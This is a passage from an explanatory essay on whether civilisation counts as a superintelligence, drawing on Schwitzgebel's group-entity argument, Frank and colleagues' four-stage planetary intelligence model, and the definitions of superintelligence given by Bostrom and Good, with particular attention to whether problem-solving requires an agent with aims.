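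Nobody knows which theory of consciousness is right, but whether civilisation is a superintelligence doesn't depend on the answer. Rabbits probably have experiences even though they can't do algebra, and a pocket calculator presumably feels nothing when it does arithmetic. Schwitzgebel's argument requires only that the United States be as sophisticated as a rabbit, and he calls it "a rather dumb group entity". He also suggests that humanity as a whole may do less as a unit than the United States does, so his argument might not extend to civilisation.

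### Planetary intelligence

Some scientists look for intelligence on a larger scale still. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, use "planetary intelligence" for collective knowledge that operates across a whole planet and plays a part in how its systems work. They describe four stages:

1. In an immature biosphere, life exists but has little influence on the planet's air and oceans.
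2. In a mature biosphere, life changes them in ways that help life to continue.
3. In an immature technosphere, technology affects the whole planet and undermines the systems it depends on.
4. In a mature technosphere, technology helps to maintain those systems.

Frank and colleagues put the Earth at the third stage, mainly because people are changing the climate without being able to manage the results. On their account, mature planetary intelligence does not exist here yet and may never. They call the idea a "thought experiment", according to the University of Rochester, where Frank works, and we know of no other inhabited planet to compare with ours.

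Their standard differs from intelligence in Bostrom's sense, since he allowed that a collective superintelligence might neglect the risks that would end it. The standard also doesn't require an agent. Microbes filled the Earth's air with oxygen without trying to. A planet could presumably reach the fourth stage through good treaties and carbon prices, without becoming a single mind.

### Solving problems without aims

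The simplest reply to the objection that civilisation isn't an agent is that it doesn't need aims to solve problems. Markets share out tin and evolution produced eyes, though neither has aims. If superintelligence only means solving problems well, humanity doesn't need to be an agent to be superintelligent.

The best-member test and Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence depend only on how well a system performs, so neither requires a single agent. Civilisation can pass the first on many tasks without having any aims. It fails the second because Bostrom requires performance far beyond that of any current cognitive system, and civilisation is one of those systems. It is less clear whether Good's definition requires aims, because deciding what is worth doing may be one of the "intellectual activities" that his machine has to be better at than any person.

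Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires an intellect. If an intellect is anything that solves intellectual problems, the scientific community is one, and Bostrom needed his other reason to exclude it, which was that it performs much worse than a human brain in many fields. If an intellect has to be an agent, he was right that the scientific community is not one, and neither is humanity.

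The epistemic part of the efficiency test doesn't require aims either. The instrumental part does, because it measures strategies against the agent's own aims, and humanity as a whole doesn't seem to have any. When people say civilisation made a mistake over the infant feeding fluid, they are judging it by the aim of keeping babies alive, which nearly everybody shares. That's a fair standard for a civilisation, but the aim belongs to the people in it.
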